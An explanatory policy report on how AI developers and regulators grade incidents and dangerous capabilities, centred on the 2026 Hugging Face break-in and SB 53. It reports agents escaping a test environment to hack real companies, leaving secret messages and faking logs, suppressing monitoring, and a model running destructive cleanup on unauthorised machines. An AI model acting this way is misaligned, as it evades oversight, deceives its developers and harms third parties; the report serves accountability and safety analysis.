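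For its most closely regulated general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition also requires harm, but property damage well below $1 billion can qualify. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

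### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) running on these models escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

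The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test days later and announced this on 21 July.

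Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's conditions soon after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the event was arguably not reportable.

They were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they had used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public evidence did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of their limited investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than escaping does.

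The next condition concerns the kind of test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the type of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because the test must be designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment but, as far as anyone knows, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

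By contrast, KQED reports that in a test Anthropic ran in April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, which it did. An exclusion for planned tests makes sense there, because the researcher had asked for the escape. But Mythos also found a way to the wider internet, which the challenge didn't require, so part of its behaviour may have fallen outside what the test was designed to elicit.

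Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm and was far from a mass-casualty disaster. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities makes some disaster slightly more likely, so the condition would exclude little if it counted every increase. The argument that the event met the condition is that it was both an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and California's definition of catastrophic risk lists both.

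Much depends on what "materially" means, and the law does not specify whether to measure the increase in relative or absolute terms. Suppose an expert put the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 before the break-in and 1 in 500 after it. The risk has doubled, which sounds material, but it has risen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Requiring every condition at once also makes it easier for a developer to conclude honestly that an incident falls below the line. Suppose that a company lawyer thinks each of the three conditions has a 70 percent chance of applying, and that they are independent. The chance that all three apply is

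0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

so the lawyer might conclude that the incident probably doesn't qualify. But in a civil case, an American court normally considers each condition separately and asks whether it is more likely than not. On the same estimates, the court would find that the incident did qualify.

### Who decided that it did not qualify?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His statement is the closest thing to an outside assessment, and it is evidence that OpenAI did not stretch the definition to avoid reporting. But Snow spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. His opinion also does not bind the courts or the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

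A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. This is true, but it leaves unclear which of the conditions the event failed to meet. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. OpenAI may have believed it had to, since the EU code specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches, or it may have done so as a precaution. If it had to, the same event was reportable in the EU but not in California because the rules differed, not because OpenAI was more candid with the EU. GovAI also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after a report.

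OpenAI's voluntary disclosure gave the public more detail than California's short form would have given the state, but OpenAI also decided what it would cover. The outside investigators agreed not to judge the company's response, and they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

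California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws in its heading, not SB 53. Under those laws he can argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered others, without proving that a critical safety incident occurred. The unfair-competition penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so 400 violations by one defendant would equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

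The lawsuit contains the best available indication of how many incidents remain undisclosed. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, Xinhua reports, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, or at most about a third. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office details of the full set.

These numbers do not show that OpenAI misgraded the other 53 or more incidents. Many could have been minor, such as an agent opening an off-limits website. A list of all the incidents ranked by severity, with the public ones marked, would be more informative. The gap would be fairly innocent if OpenAI had disclosed the worst incidents and left out the trivial ones, but if it had disclosed mainly incidents that outsiders already knew about, that would suggest it was disclosing what it could not hide.

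OpenAI disputes the criticism. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

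The case could make other developers more reluctant to volunteer information. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that come forward attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Bonta has since sued OpenAI. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But Bonta is objecting to incomplete disclosure as well as to the testing itself, so a company could conclude that it is safer either to say nothing or to disclose everything.

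### Other incidents of 2026

One day before its Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused the model. This disclosure is somewhat better evidence of openness than the Hugging Face one, because no victim had already announced an attack. But OpenAI may already have known that it would soon have to explain a much larger escape.

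Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September and describes them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what it wanted, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

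Anthropic thus graded its models' behaviour fairly harshly, but it also found that they had not tried to conceal anything. That second finding matters more under state law, because the fourth category requires deception. Nothing suggests that the finding was wrong. An outside investigator would still want to check it more than any other part of the assessment, because Anthropic was assessing its own models and the finding keeps the incidents below the reporting threshold.

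In July, KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such failures. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. "Confirmed" could mean that Meta and Google came forward on their own or that they responded to questions, so these cases are weak evidence of disclosure beyond what the law requires.

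The most troubling case for OpenAI is one it did not disclose. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this incident either. If OpenAI knew in May that its agents were responsible, it kept quiet about an attack that nobody had traced to it, then disclosed the July attack after the victim had gone public. If it noticed something odd in May but did not trace the cause, it failed in investigating the incident rather than in grading it. The public evidence does not show which happened. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the July attack.

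Of these events, the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to a possible case of lenient self-grading, because the evidence of deception grew stronger after the first public judgements. The high reporting threshold is enough to explain the others. A website attack that injures nobody falls outside the first three categories however honestly the developer describes it, and outside the fourth unless the model also deceived its developer.

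### OpenAI's internal severity scale

Developers also grade incidents on their own scales. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published a week before Hugging Face announced the break-in, uses a scale from 0 to 4 for actions a model takes against its user's wishes. Level 3 covers behaviour a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting stored data without permission, disabling a monitoring system, and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

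OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by having each continue real coding sessions by OpenAI staff from the same point. A simulator stood in for the files and tools so that the models could not damage anything. An automated monitor sorted each continuation by the type and severity of any misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol took severity level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model for real work. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach level 4, which only artificial tests of the monitor had ever triggered.

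In one real session, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive cleanup on them, which may have lost somebody's unsaved work. The system card doesn't give a severity level for this example, but a user would have good reason to object strongly.

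Level 3 and the legal definition measure different things. Losing a day's work may rate a 3, but it is not a critical safety incident. Disabling a monitoring system is also a 3, but is much closer to the conduct in the fourth legal category. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply, but the developer would still have to decide whether the agent had used deception and whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

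The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on why a model acted. A model that turns off a monitor because the monitor is interfering with a coding task would stay at level 3, while one that does so as a step in a longer effort to escape oversight would reach level 4. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to infer the motive from the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete, so some grades could be too low. Still, a single automated grader is less able than a manager to make an exception for one embarrassing case.

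There is little sign that OpenAI used the scale to make its new model look better. It published an unfavourable comparison when it released GPT-5.6, and no state reporting duty begins at level 3 or 4. But OpenAI warns in the system card that the severity levels are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, so outsiders cannot use them to track the trend over several releases. The scale is also separate from the cyber capability levels in OpenAI's safety framework, so it cannot be used to determine whether the models in the Hugging Face attack had reached "Critical", the top level.

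### California's plans to move the line

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future laws, and argues that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The current definition did little to serve that aim in summer 2026, when state officials learned about the most important incident of the year much as everyone else did, from announcements by the companies involved.

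On 18 September, California Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which told state agencies to consult national experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. Among other changes, the agencies were to assess broadening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not accuse any developer of misapplying the existing definition.

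Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for expanded incident reporting and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies. The recommendations would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

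These are proposals, and the existing definition remains in force until the Legislature changes it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If lawmakers make loss of control reportable even when nobody is hurt, developers will have to report many more events, but they will also have to decide what counts as losing control. An agent that opens one forbidden web page and corrects itself could become a new borderline case.

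## How does a developer decide which side of a capability threshold a model is on?

A developer can grade a model's capabilities before anything has gone wrong. To find out whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the developer has to define the danger, choose tests, get the model to perform at its best and decide what the results mean. The choices made at each step can raise or lower the grade, even if everyone involved is honest.

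### Choosing the threat and writing the threshold

The developer first decides which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a danger must meet before the company tracks it. The ability must have a plausible route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, and a realistic scenario must lead to harm on that scale. The harm must be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to undo.

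OpenAI decided that biological weapons meet its criteria for tracking a capability but persuasion does not, and it stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. Its reason was that persuasion needs remedies across society, but it now has no threshold that a highly persuasive model could cross. Google DeepMind does track harmful manipulation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

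The grade also depends on how the threshold is worded. OpenAI grades a model "High" for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what they could have done using the tools of 2021. The fixed date tends to raise grades. If OpenAI compared each model with last year's chatbots instead, every new model might add only a little help and none might ever cross the threshold. The word "meaningful" could raise or lower the grade, depending on how OpenAI interprets it. OpenAI's top cyber level, "Critical", also has vague wording. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems, and a developer whose model had broken into three could be unsure, in good faith, whether that was enough.

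Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is the probable reason. If computing power and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, models effectively grow 9-fold, so a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Somebody still has to judge how much of the acceleration came from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power. Anthropic requires only that automation be a "plausible" cause of much of it, which makes it more likely that a model will be classified as over the threshold.

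### Choosing the tests

No developer can let novices build a real weapon, so it needs substitutes. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common kinds:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's test scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests a skill whose absence stops most attackers, such as laboratory technique.
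- A threat simulation has novices attempt a harmless version of the task, some with the model's help and some without.

All three can miss a dangerous ability. If the developer graded the older model too low, a relative assessment of the new one will also be too low. A bottleneck assessment is misleading if the experts chose the wrong skill, perhaps because a novice could pay a laboratory to do that step. Simulations are more realistic but expensive, so they may involve few people. Suppose 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it. The success rate has tripled, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance nearly one time in four if the model were useless. A developer that insisted on statistical significance would conclude it had found no effect.

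Tests can also make a model look too capable, for example if its training data contained the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. This is good practice, provided that a developer does it whatever the score.

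### Getting the model to do its best

A model may fail a test because it refuses to answer or lacks a suitable prompt or tool. Drawing out its full ability is called elicitation, and poor elicitation nearly always makes the score too low. OpenAI commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available.

Anthropic (2026), in the public log of changes to its policy, acknowledges that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked two basic techniques. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The other was best-of-N, in which it makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. The second can make a large difference. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is

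1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

For an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, the model's effective success rate is 83 percent, even if the developer reports 30 percent. Anthropic itself disclosed the omission, and it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low.

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Even so, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That was a decision about monitoring rather than a formal grade, but the low estimate removed a safeguard, as a low grade can.

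### Interpreting the results and deciding

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Setting them early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how reliable it thinks the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine the model's classification.

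The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the group can conclude without further testing that the model is below the capability threshold. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it.

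A low score can therefore end the assessment, while a high score leads to further tests that may lower the grade. This is a sensible way to use a cheap screening test if the test rarely misses a dangerous model. If it misses many, the procedure is biased towards low grades, because nobody retests the models it missed.

Outside experts might notice an ability that the tests missed, or explain why a high score exaggerates the danger, but the developer usually decides whether to consult them and whom to ask. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who assess a model from those who build it. This helps with the tests but not with the final decision, which senior executives make. They have a stake in the launch date, but they also have a reason to be cautious, because they would have to answer for a disaster.

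### How three frameworks compare

The comparison below uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (effective 8 July 2026), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, but it was still applying the 2025 thresholds in September. The wording of Google DeepMind's threshold comes from version 3.0, as METR quotes it.

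| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training | "Uplift in reference scenarios" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
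| What happens in doubt | Holistic judgement, sometimes with a precautionary high grade | Anthropic keeps its existing protections and publishes its reasoning about the risk | Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches the threshold |

OpenAI states in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time. It did so again on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused some work on the model more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion.

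Anthropic's safeguards now depend less on which side of a threshold it places a model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, lists the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt at each threshold, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt them alone. It has more modest plans of its own, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. For weapons that novices might make, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections. This change gives Anthropic less reason to place a model below a threshold, but it also weakens the guarantee the public gets when Anthropic places a model above one.

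Crossing the automated-research threshold can still trigger an extra obligation for Anthropic. It must commission a full outside review of its risk report if the report covers a model above the threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, so the review isn't automatic if it decides the model hasn't. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised extra risk reports for its most capable models so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

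Google DeepMind relies on early warnings. Version 2.0 of its framework described tests with an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may be crossing a capability threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before a broad release, meaning a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest changes but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

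### Who has to prove what?

Suppose a model scores 46 percent on a biology test with a warning level of 50 percent and a margin of error of 6 points. Its true score is probably between 40 and 52. A developer could apply either of two rules:

- **Permissive rule:** the model is below the line unless the developer can show that it is above. The bottom of the range would have to exceed 50. It is 46 − 6 = 40, so the grade is *below*.
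- **Precautionary rule:** the model is above the line unless the developer can show that it is below. The top of the range would have to be under 50. It is 46 + 6 = 52, so the grade is *above*.

The two rules give opposite grades for any score from 44 to 56. A developer that wants a low grade benefits from a noisy test under the permissive rule and from a precise one under the precautionary rule. If a less precise test had a margin of 12 points, for example, a model could score as high as 62 and stay below the line under the permissive rule, but it would need to score less than 38 under the precautionary rule.

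At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a margin of 6 points corresponds to a test of roughly 265 independent questions. With 620 questions, the margin would shrink to about 3.9 points. A score of 46 would then put the top of the range at 49.9, so the model would be below the line under both rules.

That margin covers only chance variation, though. If the developer suspects that better elicitation would add up to 5 points, the top of the range moves from 49.9 to almost 55, and asking more test questions won't remove that added uncertainty. The permissive rule is also less reckless than it looks if experts think the real danger starts at 70 percent, because a warning level of 50 is then already quite cautious.

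The precautionary rule can delay a harmless model, and as models improve, developers may find it hard to prove that any new one is below the line. The high grade would then no longer distinguish the models that most need attention. OpenAI has nevertheless moved towards taking on the burden of proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing the framework for them.

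### How California makes a voluntary promise binding

Before SB 53, a company could legally violate its own safety framework. The act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so California's Attorney General can now seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it.

This can favour vague promises. Suppose one company promises to delay release if a model scores at least 50 percent on a named test, and another promises to delay release if a model offers "significant uplift" in light of all the evidence. Both companies release models that score 53 percent on that test. The first company has broken its promise, and the Attorney General needs only the score to prove it. The second can reply that other evidence outweighed the test. The models may be equally dangerous, but the company that wrote the clearer rule is in more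 legal trouble. In the earlier inequality, vague wording lowers p, the chance that somebody detects a false grade and can show that it was false.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate documents. On 28 May, OpenAI published a governance framework that it designates as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026), and it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. It did this three months after the Midas Project accused it of breaking its own rules. The separation may limit OpenAI's legal exposure, but there is also an innocent reason for it, since SB 53 covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. A company that ignored its voluntary framework could still face a claim that it had misled the public.

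Developers may also have honest reasons for vague wording. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. A precise rule can also become obsolete, because once a model gets a perfect score on a test, as Astra did, the test can't measure further improvement. SB 53 allows developers to revise their frameworks if they publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. A developer can therefore replace an outdated test, or loosen a threshold that its next model is about to cross.

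### What the EU requires and can enforce

The EU's code of practice leaves developers less freedom. Its signatories must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, according to the text that METR reproduces, they must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

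OpenAI's governance framework shows the influence and limits of these rules. It covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI no longer tracks in its Preparedness Framework. But it sets no tiers for that risk, and OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release often works better than testing it beforehand. The document is a public summary, so OpenAI may have given regulators more detail.

The code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip the evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The developer makes that comparison itself, so this exception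 creates another threshold where it has a reason to grade its model's risk low. OpenAI's public summary is looser, since it says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Providers must show that they comply, either by signing the code or by other means. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can fine a provider and require it to reduce a risk, restrict access to the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

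## Have developers graded their models just below the line?

No public evidence proves that a frontier developer lowered a grade to avoid a duty. OpenAI's records do include one model that missed a threshold by a margin small enough to be due to chance, and the company's low grades for AI self-improvement are based on weak tests. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all applied stricter safeguards to models that they weren't sure needed them.

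The table lists grades that came close to a line or crossed one, with the reasons the companies gave in their launch documents and announcements. Most of the entries are OpenAI's because its cyber grade rose two levels in seven months, and because its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include enough scores to show how close some of the decisions were.

| Date | Model and danger | Grade | Reason and margin | What happened next |
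|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them | Later Opus models kept the safeguards |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyber | Below the critical level | Passed the alert threshold | Google sped up work on safeguards |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, biological weapons | Undecided, safeguards as a precaution | Passed the alert threshold | Google continued testing |
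| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, cyber | Below High | Too inconsistent | A successor was High in February |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | High, as a precaution | Passed all three tests | Later flagship models were also High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, self-improvement | Below High | No better than its predecessor on two tests | OpenAI replaced both tests in July |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, cyber | High, below Critical | No complete attack on hardened software | OpenAI repeated the grade in August |
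| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, biological weapons | High, below Critical | 0.529 on the closest test, against a mark of 0.600 | OpenAI kept the grade in August |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, self-improvement | Below High | Still failed many hard research tasks | OpenAI kept the grade without retesting |
| August 2026 | Astra, cyber | Possibly Critical | OpenAI could not rule it out | Critical on 1 September |

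### How OpenAI's cyber grade reached High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) called the model "very capable" in cybersecurity but graded it below High. OpenAI had found that past cyberattacks that did severe harm each required three skills: discovering useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid detection. A model had to do well on a test of each skill before OpenAI would consider it High. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short on hacking contests and on CVE-Bench, which measures how consistently a model can break into web applications. The Safety Advisory Group recommended the lower grade but also told OpenAI's leaders to make the tests harder and invest faster in safeguards.

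Requiring a model to pass every test favours low grades, much as requiring an incident to meet every legal condition does. If models that deserve a High grade had an 80 percent chance of passing each of the three tests, and the tests were independent, OpenAI would grade about half of them too low. OpenAI justifies the requirement by saying that the tests are easier than real attacks. Its simulated networks, for example, had no defenders who might notice the intruder and respond, so a model could pass all three tests and still be unable to attack a well-defended target.

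GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule this out. It had rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because that model was not consistent enough. Yet on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts per model, so the gap was about three successes. The standard error of the difference in scores is about 4.5 percentage points even if every attempt was independent, so the two models may have been equally consistent. They tied on the hacking contests.

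So of the models in the record, GPT-5.2-Codex comes closest to having been graded just below a line. The third test gives OpenAI a better reason for treating the two models differently, since GPT-5.3-Codex broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks and GPT-5.2-Codex broke into 8.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested both generations and found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than the older GPT-5, which supports the low grade. However, Irregular had not made full use of a feature that lets the model keep working on very long tasks, and OpenAI considered that ability one of the main reasons for the model's improvement. This makes Irregular's finding less convincing as support for the grade.

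Irregular's results in February are harder to reconcile with the grades. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had graded below High, succeeded more often than GPT-5.3-Codex at attacking simulated networks (100 percent versus 86 percent) and at finding and exploiting flaws (80 percent versus 72 percent). Either OpenAI had graded GPT-5.2 Thinking too low, or GPT-5.3-Codex was not High and the precaution was unnecessary. Irregular ran the models with different software, which may explain part of the difference.

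The timing could also look suspicious, because OpenAI announced its first High cyber grade on the same day as the safeguards for it, which had taken months to build. It may have had a reason to keep GPT-5.2-Codex below the line until they were ready. But OpenAI had predicted in November that its models would reach High in the near future, and an honest developer would also start building safeguards early if it expected that. OpenAI also graded GPT-5.3-Codex High when it could have kept the model below the line by citing its own statement that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for High.

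### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project complained that OpenAI gave the model a High grade but omitted the safeguards against misbehaviour that this grade required. OpenAI responded that its framework was ambiguous and that only models with long-range autonomy needed these safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected that defence in a post on X that Nolan quoted, writing that, from reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

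The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but a model can improve and still have too little autonomy to need the safeguards.

More seriously, OpenAI used two different standards of proof in one decision. It graded the model High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule High out. It had no definitive measure of autonomy, yet it concluded that the model fell short. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

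OpenAI also published its clarification just as the rule could apply to a model. Only internal records could show whether the company had adopted that interpretation before the tests. California's Attorney General declined to say whether his office was investigating.

### Did the models in the break-in reach Critical?

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI graded GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity capability as High but below Critical. OpenAI had let the model search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software for days at a time. The model found promising flaws and gained partial control of some programs, but never produced a complete working attack. Irregular also found that it struggled against hardened targets. The UK's AI Security Institute judged it capable of attacking small companies with weak security once it was inside their networks. These findings all support a grade of High but below Critical.

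Between 11 and 13 July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to reach Critical:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened, critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*, Nolan (2026) quoted several critics who thought the break-in met this definition. Calvin said the unreleased model appeared to qualify. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a plain reading would put the models at Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models were Critical and promised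 a technical report instead.

Johnston conceded that the first condition was open to dispute. The agents had exploited unknown flaws, but perhaps not the most severe kind, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. The word "many" also favours OpenAI, since the agents attacked only a few organisations.

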